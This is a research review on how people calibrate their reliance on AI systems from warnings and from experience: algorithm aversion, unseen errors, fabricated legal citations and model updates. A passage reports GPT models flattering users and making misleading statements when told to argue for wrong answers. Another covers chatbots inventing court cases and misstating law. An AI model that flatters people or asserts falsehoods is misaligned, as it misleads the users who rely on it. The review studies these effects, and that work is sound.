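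The people who took more risks may have been choosing well, because the risky button paid 11.5 cents on average, more than the safe one. By Tversky and Kahneman's formula, people give a stated 0.1% chance of a loss a weight of about 0.8%, enough to make the safe button look much better. So the early warning may have made people too cautious, and safe experience before the warning may have kept the others from overreacting. The experiments show that order matters, but not which order leads to better decisions. In the running example, where checking is the better policy, a late warning would help less than an early one if users behaved like these participants.

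Fifty safe outcomes were also almost no evidence against the warning, because with a risk of 1 in 1,000, 95% of people would see no loss in 50 presses. AI errors are usually much more common than that. A user who finds no errors in 50 answers and then reads that the system is wrong 5% of the time has some reason to doubt the figure, unless they missed errors. A system with that error rate would get 50 answers in a row right only 8% of the time.

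A possible example from outside the laboratory is cisapride, a drug for digestive problems. In 1995 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered its strongest type of warning for the drug. Use then fell by 17% among new patients but rose by 2% among those who had taken it before, according to figures that Barron and colleagues cite. The existing patients may have discounted the warning, but they may also have known that the drug suited them. An AI company that adds a warning about a newly discovered weakness could face the same problem, since the regular users who depend most on the system will have had the longest run of good results.

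### When descriptions still help experienced users

A description can also lose its influence because people have already learned what it contains. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues tested when this happens by having people draw 100 cards from several decks, some of which made money on average and some of which lost it. Everyone saw the result of each draw, and half also had a complete and accurate list of each deck's payoffs on screen throughout.

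In the first experiment, 100 people chose among four decks. People who had descriptions picked the good decks 74% of the time, compared with 56% for those who didn't. The descriptions still helped in the last 20 draws, when the figures were 79% and 64%. A second experiment, with shuffled cards, gave nearly the same results.

The third experiment, with 540 people, varied the number of decks and the number of possible payoffs in each deck.

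| | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of descriptions, by number of decks | 3 points | 12 points | 7 points |
| Benefit of descriptions, by number of payoffs per deck | 10 points | 13 points | None |

The benefit of descriptions is the increase in how often people chose good decks. With two decks, people could learn which was better by trying them. With six payoffs per deck, experience was a poor guide, but the descriptions were so long that they didn't help either. The pattern is clearer for payoffs than for decks, where the three benefits may differ only by chance.

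The descriptions in these experiments agreed with what people saw. When the two conflict, people seem to give a description less weight the less plausible their own results make it look, as Weiss-Cohen and colleagues found in earlier work. A stated accuracy of 95% may therefore have little effect on someone who has seen the system fail every few answers, or on someone who has never noticed an error.

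The results for six payoffs suggest keeping any description of an AI system's weaknesses short. A user could take in a note that the system often gets dates wrong in legal documents, and would then know which answers to check. They can't learn that from an overall accuracy figure or a few dozen correct answers. A document that lists 40 known weaknesses might be more complete but have less effect.

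## Why does one visible mistake sometimes drive people away?

A few early outcomes can lead some people to give too little weight to an algorithm's rare errors and others to abandon it after one mistake. Most users of a reliable system see no errors at first and become relaxed about them, while an unlucky minority see one soon. If those people stop using the system, they never learn that they were unlucky. Algorithm aversion is also a narrower finding than its reputation suggests, because the best-known experiments used a model that made frequent errors, and people who keep receiving an algorithm's advice after an error often start relying on it again.

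### Choosing between a model and a person

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes five studies of how people choose between a statistical model and a human forecaster. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They used details such as test scores and work experience to predict real students' percentile ranks among their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same details. One group first watched the model make predictions for 15 students and saw the true results. A second group made their own predictions and saw the true results, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their bonus for all of the next ten students, which paid $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

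People who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who hadn't, although it was the better forecaster. Among those who saw both sets of results, the model's predictions were off by 23 percentiles on average and their own by 27. Two online studies with 1,446 people found the same pattern with a different task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers. People's errors in that task were about twice as large as the model's. Another study found the pattern when 354 people chose between the model and an earlier participant, so people weren't only defending their own judgement.

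Of the people who saw both forecasters perform, 83% saw the model do better. Even those who did chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, and the difference was statistically reliable in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison. But the aversion seems to have been weaker where the model was much better. The reported test statistics imply a correlation of −0.38 between having seen both forecasters and choosing the model in the first study, but only −0.12 and −0.15 in the two airline studies.

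In all four studies, seeing the model's results lowered people's confidence in it, while seeing the human's results lowered confidence in the human in only one. Afterwards, people were about equally confident in both, yet most chose the human. Most people seem to pick a model only if they trust it more than the alternative.

These results are consistent with the finding that people underweight rare errors, because the model's errors were not rare. In the first study, its predictions would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, so only about 18% were close enough to earn money. Someone who watched 15 predictions would typically have seen 12 misses. People may have had good reason to lower their opinion of a model the researchers had called sophisticated. Their mistake was to keep relying on their own predictions, of which only 14% were close enough.

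### When the advice keeps coming

The participants in those studies made one choice that applied to everything afterward, and they saw no more results before receiving their bonus. But most users of an AI system can change their minds after every answer.

Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, tested what happens when people keep receiving advice after a serious error. In each of ten rounds, 87 people forecast a river's water level to decide how high to stack sandbags. They then saw an adviser's forecast, could revise their own, and learned the true level. The adviser's first forecast was so wrong that anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting money, but the other nine were good. Everyone saw the same advice, but the researchers told 42 participants that it came from an algorithm and 45 that it came from a human expert.

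The bad forecast did not detectably affect people's use of the algorithm more than their use of the expert. From the second round to the tenth, the weight people gave the algorithm's advice rose by about 0.3 more than the weight they gave the expert's, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference right after the error, and the later difference was only just reliable. Participants also saw the adviser's average error over 34 earlier periods, so they knew the first forecast was unusual.

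*Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* (Lin, Kim and Tong, 2026) analysed a much larger dataset of 221,000 decisions by people with diabetes, who could follow an algorithm's suggested insulin dose or choose their own. Contrary to what the 2015 studies would predict, patients reduced their use of the algorithm after its mistakes by less than they increased it after their own mistakes. The researchers then produced both patterns in a laboratory experiment, where people were harsher on the algorithm when they made a single decision and harsher on themselves when they decided repeatedly. The field data may still make patients look more forgiving than they are, since anyone who gave up on the algorithm early would contribute few decisions in which they used it.

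*Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) cites two experiments in which people's reliance on an algorithm fell faster after errors than their reliance on a human adviser, and six in which people relied on an algorithm more after seeing it predict accurately. These results are compatible because people can react strongly to an error and also learn from successes. Over a long period, a reliable system provides far more successes than errors.

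### The hot stove effect

People can only learn from a system's later successes if they are still using it. The hot stove effect is named after a cat in Mark Twain's *Following the Equator* (1897) that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids cold ones too. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that anyone who repeats what has worked and drops what hasn't will be biased against options that at first look worse than they are. People who overestimate an option keep choosing it and discover the truth, but those who underestimate it stop choosing it, so nothing corrects their mistake. The bias is strongest against risky or new options, and AI systems are both risky and new for many people.

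In the running example, the system is right 95% of the time, and 77% of users see no error in their first five answers. Suppose 1,000 people start using it and notice every error. Anyone who finds an error in the first five answers quits at once, and everyone else keeps using the system permanently.

| | Number of users | Average accuracy seen by the fifth answer | Average accuracy seen in the long run |
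|---|---|---|---|
| No error in the first five answers | 774 | 100% | 95% |
| An error in the first five answers | 226 | 52% | 52% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 89% | 85% |

The 52% figure averages people who quit after a wrong first answer, and so saw 0% accuracy, with people who quit later, having seen up to 80%. Nobody in this example misjudges what they have seen. Those who carry on have reason to think checking is a waste of time, and those who quit have reason to think the system is poor. The average opinion of the system gets worse over time because only the overestimates get corrected.

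Relying on a small sample of outcomes can therefore lead some people to neglect the risk of errors and others to abandon the system. Most people's samples contain no errors, while the rest show a much higher error rate than the system actually has. People who keep using the system may still neglect the risk after seeing more errors, because they may think of only a few past outcomes when they decide whether to rely on it.

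Abandoning the system can also waste more time than accepting its answers unchecked. Suppose that answering a question without the system takes 10 minutes. Compared with someone who checks every answer, a user who accepts them all loses half a minute per question on average, and a user who quits loses 9 minutes. The 226 who quit would then lose about five times as much time in total as the 774 who stop checking. The quitters' total loss would be greater as long as answering a question unaided takes more than about 2.7 minutes.

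Few real users would quit so readily. A single error after a good start changes little under the two-speed rule that best fitted students' estimates of a ship-classifying aid. But Denrell proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even when people use an option less after a bad start instead of abandoning it. A user who cuts back from 20 answers a day to two needs ten days to see as much new evidence as they used to see in one. Most Bayesian learners also end up underestimating the option, so a low opinion of a good system can form without faulty reasoning.

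A user who responds to an error by checking the system's answers instead of quitting still finds out how often it is right. Checking isn't possible in every job. Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* points out that people who don't act on a recommendation may never learn whether it was correct. If a manager ignores an algorithm's advice to interview someone, nobody finds out how well that person would have done the job.

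Denrell and March note that persisting for longer also means staying longer with options that really are bad. A user who decides to accept 50 answers from any new system before judging it will give a fair trial to one that is right 95% of the time. If the system is wrong 30% of the time, the same user can expect 15 errors, which would take 7.5 hours to repair at half an hour each.

The hot stove effect doesn't explain the results of the 2015 studies, because everyone who watched the model saw all its practice predictions and nobody could leave early. It also can't explain every case in which people stick with a rejection.

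### Rejecting advice again and again

Gill and colleagues had people play many rounds of rock–paper–scissors with help from an algorithm that predicted the opponent's next move. In each round, people made a provisional choice, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and then switched or kept their choice. Afterward they saw the result and what the other choice would have brought. Early errors made people use the algorithm less, and early successes made them use it more. When people had accepted advice, their next decision depended on how the round had gone, but when they had rejected it, they tended to reject it again whatever the outcome.

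The players saw the results of the advice they rejected, so missing information can't have caused this. Habit might have caused it, or people may pay less attention to advice once they have decided against it. With most AI systems, users who reject an output often don't find out whether it was right, and the hot stove effect would then add to any such habit.

In an experiment with gambles reported in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, people adapted better when an option got worse partway through than when one got better.

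| | Chose the better option after an improvement | Chose the better option after a decline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw only the result of their own choice | 44% | 67% | 23 points |
| Saw the results of both options | 52% | 64% | 12 points |

Showing people both results removed about half of the difference. The remaining half suggests that people are slow to notice an improvement even when they can see it. AI systems often improve within months, so someone who gave up on an early version may keep avoiding later ones, both because they don't see the new results and because they would be slow to notice the improvement if they did.

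### Which errors do the most damage?

Errors that look foolish to a person may harm a system's reputation the most. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people expect the same tasks to be difficult for AI as for humans. A person who fails at something easy is probably bad at harder things too, so people draw the same conclusion about an AI, even where it doesn't follow.

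Their laboratory experiments used 414 school mathematics problems and ChatGPT 3.5, an early model. It solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person, and its failures were unrelated to how difficult people found a problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard, though this expectation was about half as strong as it was for a randomly chosen person. They also lowered their estimates of its performance more after it failed an easy problem than after a hard one.

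Dreyfuss and Raux then showed 905 parents and expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot. Dewey had misunderstood every question and given a useless answer, but some misunderstandings were more reasonable than others. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice about where to install one is useless but related, while advice about baby food is baffling. Unreasonable answers reduced people's estimates of Dewey's performance by 80% more than reasonable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen unreasonable answers asked for a link to the chatbot instead of a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable ones. Only about six people in the first group (1.3%) and 15 in the second (3.3%) later used Dewey.

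*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* tested a similar idea and found little effect on behaviour. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, and its errors were on the simplest ones for some people and on the most complex for others. After seeing a summary of the tool's record, participants bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, where each success earned 50 cents. They could use it only if their bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price, so their best strategy was to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

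| Errors in ten diagrams | Average bid | Value of the chance if the tool's record continued |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

More errors led to lower bids, but bids fell by only 6 cents while the value of the chance fell by 20 cents. The people who had seen a single error undervalued the tool most. The experiment can't show how much of their caution the first error caused, because every group saw at least one error and these people may also have disliked the risk or doubted their ability to write instructions for the tool.

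People who had seen errors on simple diagrams bid about 1 cent less than those who had seen errors on complex ones. That difference could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a difference of about 3 cents, which is as large as the effect of two extra errors. Errors on simple diagrams did lower people's stated expectations of AI more than errors on complex ones did. The diagram experiment's results therefore match Dreyfuss and Raux's on attitudes but show no clear effect on what people would pay. The researchers suggest that people may accept strange failures if they can see the pattern. If a tool fails on every simple diagram, people can predict its failures even though they are odd, whereas Dewey's users could hardly guess which question it would misread next.

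In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) studied how an AI's errors in one task affect people's use of it for another. They asked 611 people to predict how much water two fictional crops would need. People received a simple rule for one crop, which made them fairly accurate, but had to work out a rule for the other themselves. They could also leave either prediction to an AI. When the AI made the best possible predictions for the crop with the rule, people used it less for that crop if it made systematic errors on the other. The tasks were independent, so those errors provided no information about the crop with the rule.

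This fits with Dreyfuss and Raux's view that people judge an AI's general ability from individual failures. In one of their experiments, the AI was better than people at hard problems and worse at easy ones. After 60 rounds with feedback, 34% of participants still chose to use it for both kinds of problem when it had a name and a human manner, compared with 15% when it was presented as an anonymous "black box". People may find it easier to see that an AI is good at one thing and bad at another when it seems less like a person.

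The two studies conflict over errors on easy tasks. If these errors are the clearest sign of low ability, people who saw the AI fail on the crop with the rule should have used it less for the harder crop. Erlei and colleagues found that such errors could make people use it more for that crop. Perhaps people saw the AI as a specialist, useful for the task they couldn't do themselves. The crop with the rule was also easy only because people had been given that rule, so failing at it may not have looked like a sign of low ability.

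### What favours neglect and what favours abandonment

Five conditions seem to affect whether one visible mistake drives people away. Most of the evidence comes from short experiments that varied only one or two of them, so it's uncertain how they combine.

| | Favours neglecting errors | Favours abandoning the system |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The first error follows many correct answers | The first error comes almost at once |
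| Severity | Errors are small or understandable | An error is costly or looks senseless |
| Visibility | Users rarely discover errors | Errors are obvious |
| Alternative | Other ways of working are slow or less accurate | Users feel able to do the work themselves |
| Feedback | Users keep seeing correct answers | Users stop seeing the system's answers |

*When Algorithms Err* reports two experiments in which a large early error caused a substantial and lasting fall in reliance, while a large late error had a smaller, temporary effect. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people assessed 14 legal cases with AI advice. Early and late errors both reduced people's stated trust, but only early errors reduced their reliance, and both trust and reliance recovered. Reacting more strongly to early errors is partly sensible, because one error in five answers is much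 stronger evidence that a system is unreliable than one error in 100.

Whether people recover from an early error may depend on how they can use the advice. *When Algorithms Err* found that the timing of errors made no significant difference when people had more control over how to use the predictions. The flood forecasters had this kind of control because they could move their own forecast part of the way towards the algorithm's. They came back to the algorithm after its very bad start. Someone who has to accept or reject a system outright cannot return to it gradually.

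In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images that an AI had classified, with at most one error. Average trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a severe error came on the last image. It was 3.35 when a mild error came last. Late errors may have seemed worse because people rated their trust only once, at the end, so those who saw the error last had no chance to regain confidence. The experiment also didn't measure reliance, which in the legal cases held up after late errors even though trust fell.

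In that experiment, the severity of a mistake had a clear effect on trust mainly when people imagined themselves as military operators. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." This fits the idea that people remember extreme outcomes especially well. Erlei and colleagues also found moderate evidence that people left the harder crop to the AI less often when its errors were rare and large than when they were small and constant. The half-hour repairs in the running example are rare, large errors, so they may drive away more users than frequent small corrections would.

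People compare a system with whatever else they could use. In *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022), aversion disappeared as the AI's error became smaller or the human forecaster's became larger. People's opinion of their own ability can have the same effect as their actual ability. In a study by Dietvorst and colleagues, 206 people saw both their own results and the model's. Some would be paid for any prediction within 20 percentiles of the correct answer, an easier target than the others had. They were more confident in their own predictions than the others and less likely to choose the model, although the groups' confidence in the model did not differ.

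Showing people how they compare with the algorithm can therefore help. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) told people an algorithm's accuracy and gave them training and feedback on their own accuracy, which encouraged them to rely on the algorithm selectively. Users who know they make more errors than the system have a reason to keep using it after a bad answer, and so to keep learning how often it fails.

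## What do users learn when they cannot see the errors?

Users who can't see an AI system's errors tend to overestimate its reliability. A wrong answer that causes no visible trouble looks like a right one, so even someone who weighs the evidence perfectly would end up too confident. Any tendency to underweight rare errors would add to this overconfidence. Better systems may make the problem worse, because they give users fewer errors to learn from and the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

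### Errors that leave no trace

Jones and colleagues give several reasons why language model users seldom get the immediate feedback that gambling experiments provide. People mostly ask about things they don't already know, so they find it hard to recognise a wrong answer. The effects of bad advice about money, diet or a career may take years to appear. When a job application fails, the applicant can't tell whether the AI's advice was to blame. Some questions, such as who was right in a quarrel, never get a definite answer.

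If 10% of a system's answers are wrong and a user notices 30% of those errors, the user will notice about three errors in 100 answers, so the system will seem 97% reliable. After 10,000 answers, it will still seem 97% reliable, and the user will be much more confident in that figure.

In the running example, where the system is wrong 5% of the time, accepting answers unchecked saves time only if errors are rarer than 1 in 30. A user who notices fewer than two-thirds of the errors will see them less often than that. In the long run, this user's own record will favour the worse policy, without any bias in how they treat rare outcomes. (This assumes that the unnoticed errors still do half an hour's worth of damage to somebody. If they do no harm, the user is right to ignore them.)

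Even a user who notices every error needs a long record to rule out a moderate error rate. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ answers in a row without an error is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a user sees no errors in 100 answers, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of answers. If the user notices only 30% of errors, the rate could be as high as about 10%. To be confident that errors are rarer than 1 in 30, a user who notices every error would need to see about 90 answers in a row without one. A user who notices 30% of errors would need about 300.

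| The system's reliability | Average errors in 100 answers | Chance of noticing none, if the user recognises every error | Chance of noticing none, if the user recognises 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | Less than 0.01% | 5% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 22% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 97% |

Someone who notices 30% of the errors made by a 99% reliable system will notice about one error in every 330 uses. That is far too few errors to learn which kinds of question the system gets wrong.

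The share of errors that users notice may also fall as a system improves. Suppose developers cut the error rate from 10% to 5%, mostly by removing obvious mistakes, and users who used to notice three errors in 100 answers now notice one in 200. The error rate users see has fallen to a sixth of what it was, although the true rate has only halved.

Checking gives users better evidence, but only if they don't choose what to check by how suspicious it looks. Suppose five of 100 answers are wrong, and a user checks the ten that look odd and finds three errors. That is an error rate of 30% among the answers they checked, or an apparent 3% among all 100, when the true rate is 5%. A random sample would give the true rate on average. Users who stop checking keep using the system but no longer see its failures, which is the opposite of the hot stove effect.

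When feedback is delayed, errors build up before users can learn from them. A user who accepts 20 answers a day and finds out about errors 20 working days later will have accepted 400 answers before the first feedback arrives. At an error rate of 5%, about 20 of those answers will be wrong, and repairing them will take ten hours.

### Judging a system by whether it agrees

People who get no feedback still form an opinion of a system, based partly on how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested this with the speed-dating task that Yin and colleagues had used. In their first experiment, 301 people each judged 30 dates with a model's help. People in a pilot study had felt confident about the first 20 dates. Depending on the group, the model gave the same answer as most people on 40%, 70% or 100%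 of these 20 dates. In every group, the model was correct on 70% of them, but participants never learned this.

For the last ten dates, which people found hard to judge, everyone saw the same predictions. People who had agreed with the model more often on earlier dates switched to its answer more often. The difference between the groups with the most and the least agreement was about half a standard deviation. People also thought the model was more accurate and competent when it had agreed with them more often, and they followed it more whether it was right or wrong.

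Most people had been confidently wrong about six of the first 20 dates. The model that always agreed with the majority made the same six mistakes, so it could not have corrected any of them. People relied least on the model that agreed with the majority on only 40% of the dates, though its errors overlapped least with their own. It got all six of those dates right and made its six mistakes on dates that most people could judge for themselves.

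Agreement can mislead users about a system's reliability. Suppose a user feels sure about 100 answers and is right about 90 of them. A system that makes the same ten mistakes will agree with the user every time, while a perfect system will agree only 90 times and so look worse. Users are also least likely to notice the errors they share with a system. A language model trained on people's writing may well repeat some of their misconceptions.

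Agreement with a user's confident answers is a sensible guide to a system's reliability if those answers are nearly always right and the system does about as well on questions the user can't judge. An accountant might reasonably test a system on some accounting questions before relying on it for others, but would learn little about its knowledge of employment law. Confidence can be a poor guide even on familiar subjects. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, which used deliberately tricky questions, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

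In Lu and Yin's second experiment, 466 people were told after the first 20 dates that the model had been right about either 50% or 80% of them. Their reliance then depended on this score, and how often the model had agreed with them no longer made a detectable difference overall. Among people who saw the 80% score, those who had often disagreed with the model followed it slightly more, though this difference could be due to chance. Lu and Yin suggest that these people had begun to doubt their own judgement.

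The third experiment varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model, again without feedback. The analysis covers 308 of the 402 participants, and those 308 had similar overall agreement with the model across groups. Disagreeing with the model on a date they felt sure about made people rely on it less, but only if they had also felt sure about most of the dates on which they agreed. If they had mostly agreed on dates they were unsure about, a confident disagreement had no detectable effect. Lu and Yin worry that people who feel out of their depth in a subject may not be alarmed even when a model contradicts something they do know.

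### Noticing an error without holding it against the system

In Jones and colleagues' study, students who got no feedback followed a consistently wrong model as readily as a consistently right one. They couldn't judge their model by how often it agreed with them, as Lu and Yin's participants could, because each model agreed with them in exactly two of the first four conversations. In ordinary use, people would have had that clue, though it could have misled them as well as helped them.

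Even without feedback, though, students resisted many of the false claims. In the third experiment, when a model disagreed with a student during the first four conversations, it persuaded the student 81% of the time if it argued for the right answer and 48% of the time if it argued for the wrong one. Yet resisting false claims didn't make students warier of the model later. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the model was unreliable.

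The detection calculation therefore seems optimistic, because in it every error a user notices counts as evidence about the system. A user may instead reject a wrong answer as a difference of opinion and think no worse of the system. Knowing the subject may not help much. Students who rated themselves as more expert gave more accurate answers at the start but were no harder to persuade.

A fourth experiment, in which everyone got feedback, compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The 263 adults who received advice discussed the questions with either the model or another participant. Their final answer matched the adviser's in 83% of conversations with the model and 65% of those with a person. The model's advantage was already present in first conversations, where participants who disagreed with their adviser switched to the model's answer 83% of the time and to a person's 50% of the time.

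Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is "lost rather than gained". This doesn't quite fit the usual account of decisions from experience, in which a run of good outcomes gradually makes people less careful. If users trust a model from their first conversation, unseen errors matter mainly because they give users no reason to become more careful. A good record may still increase trust. In one exploratory comparison, a model that had been right four times persuaded 90% of people who disagreed with it, compared with 74% for a model with no record, but the difference was less clear in another version of the analysis. The experiments also covered only five conversations in a single session, and students earned nothing extra for being right, so people might behave differently over months of use or with more at stake.

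Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, studied omissions, which are especially hard to see because nothing in the text is false. They asked 200 Americans to plan four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment event. Participants could ask for advice written by ChatGPT, from which the researchers had secretly removed one important step. The instructions included the familiar notice that "GenAI systems can make mistakes" and suggested checking important information. The most complete plan for each event won $10.

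People asked for the advice 81% of the time, and about half of the plans they then wrote were more than 80% similar to it. The missing step appeared in 15% of the plans written with advice, compared with 30% of those written without. People who were worse at planning may have been more likely to ask for help, so a second study assigned 300 people at random to receive advice or not. It also removed three steps from the advice instead of one. People with advice included 18% of the missing steps, compared with 25% for people without it. These differences are modest, and people working alone also usually left the steps out.

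The advice still helped. In the second study, plans written with it contained 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5% for plans written without it. People could see that their plans were longer and more detailed, but not which steps were missing. Nobody told them how good their plans were, yet afterwards those who had received advice rated their confidence in the AI about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than those who hadn't, adjusting for their earlier confidence. The increase did not detectably carry over to the last event, which everyone planned without help. Reading a plausible answer seems to raise confidence in that answer more than it builds lasting trust in the system.

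### Fabricated citations in court

Lawyers work in one of the few settings where other people look for an AI's errors. A judge or opposing lawyer who looks up a case the AI made up will find that it doesn't exist, though usually only after someone has filed the document. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such made-up material. It listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it listed 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), a separate British tally, had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October.

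*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database doesn't try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court, so the true number of fake citations must be higher. We can't calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings involved AI. Charlotin told Robert that he didn't think there were that many cases, all things considered.

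Lawyers have been publicly warned that ChatGPT can invent cases. In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of them, and the story was reported worldwide. Willison (2025), in a post on *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls hoping that the publicity would "inoculate" other lawyers, and calls that hope naive. Appeals courts have since quoted the judge's words to others who cited invented cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a court rule change that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

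A senior Crown prosecutor in England cited a non-existent case in 2026. The reference apparently came from an AI answer in an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in The Cedar Lounge Revolution's *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), and two High Court judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed fabricated quotation marks from a brief but left in the false statements of law. By then, both lawyers had had three years of public warnings, though perhaps no one had warned them personally.

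Underweighting could explain such cases. A lawyer who has filed several AI-assisted briefs without trouble may come to treat the risk as negligible, especially if a fake citation that nobody noticed counts as a success. But ignorance could explain the English case at least as well, because someone who reads an AI answer among their search results may not think of it as using AI. Many people who represent themselves may never have heard of the problem. Other lawyers may know the risk and skip the checks because a deadline is close, or because looking up every case is tedious and they don't expect to get caught.

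We can't tell from these cases which explanation is right, because they include only people whose errors came to light and leave out lawyers who used AI just as much but checked its work. A proper test would follow a group of lawyers from their first use of a tool. If underweighting is the cause, they should check less as their run of clean filings grows. If ignorance is the cause, most offenders should be newcomers. If time pressure is the cause, lawyers who don't check the AI's work should also skip other checks when a deadline is near.

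Users who do check the answers should learn about the risk quickly. A 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library found that specialised legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Even at the lower rate, someone who checked ten answers would have an 84% chance of finding at least one error. The rates are probably lower now, since the tools have improved.

The number of new cases has been falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. But Hicks describes newer errors that a search for fake cases won't catch. Even the strongest models sometimes concede points that the client didn't need to give up, drop good arguments from earlier filings or rely on decisions that a court has set aside. They can also cite a real case for a point it doesn't support.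 A free online tool can show that a case doesn't exist, but recognising a needless concession takes a lawyer who knows the client. Visible errors may therefore be falling faster than errors as a whole. Most users wouldn't notice the difference, and a count of court decisions about made-up material wouldn't show it.

### When an update makes experience out of date

A lawyer who learned in 2023 that chatbots invent cases might now check that every cited case exists and still miss that the AI has misstated one. The lesson was right when they learned it, but the systems have changed. Companies often replace the model behind a familiar product, so a user's experience may come from a model that the product no longer uses.

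Jones and colleagues had to switch from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 for their last experiment because OpenAI withdrew the older model. On the same set of questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. When instructed to argue for a wrong answer, GPT-5 made misleading statements 84% of the time, up from 66%. GPT-4.5 backed down in 4.6% of the conversations in which it defended a wrong answer, but GPT-5 never did. Someone who had learned to test GPT-4.5 by challenging its answers might have thought GPT-5 was right because it didn't back down. However, the two models talked to different groups of people, and both were following instructions to persuade, so they may differ less in everyday use.

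An update that makes a system more accurate can lead a user to accept more errors, for example if the user has learned that the system gets dates wrong and checks only the dates.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 100 answers | 10, all in dates | 5, none in dates |
| Errors the user catches | 10 | 0 |
| Errors the user accepts | 0 | 5 |

Updates can also make a system worse at a particular user's work. Suppose reliability falls from 95% to 85% for someone who had seen 300 answers before the update and notices every error. If they give all past answers equal weight, they will still estimate its reliability at about 94% after 40 more answers. If they instead update at the slow rate from the ship experiments, which gradually discounts old evidence, their estimate will be about 88%. Discounting old evidence helps here, but it makes estimates less stable when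 reliability hasn't changed.

A user who notices only 30% of errors has little chance of detecting the fall in accuracy from 95% to 85%, because to them it looks like a fall from 98.5% to 95.5%. They would notice about two errors in 40 answers on average, up from about one in 70, and could easily put the increase down to bad luck. If errors take months to surface, the user may also blame the current version for an earlier version's mistakes.

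## Can early experience of failures make warnings work better?

Operators who experience a few failures in training check an automated aid more than operators who have only been told it can fail. This protection is incomplete and seems to cover only the kind of failure they experienced. The evidence comes mostly from simulated control rooms and cars. The description-experience gap suggests other remedies. Researchers have tested more specific warnings on people using an AI's predictions, with mixed results. The evidence for another remedy, a small penalty for accepting output without checking it, still comes from gambling experiments.

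### Failures during training

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared a warning alone with a warning plus experience of failures. Twenty-four engineering students ran a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair. All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the other half.

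The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the 10th and 13th, gave a wrong diagnosis for the last, and handled the rest correctly.

| | Warned only | Warned, and saw missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings looked up per minute while there was no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

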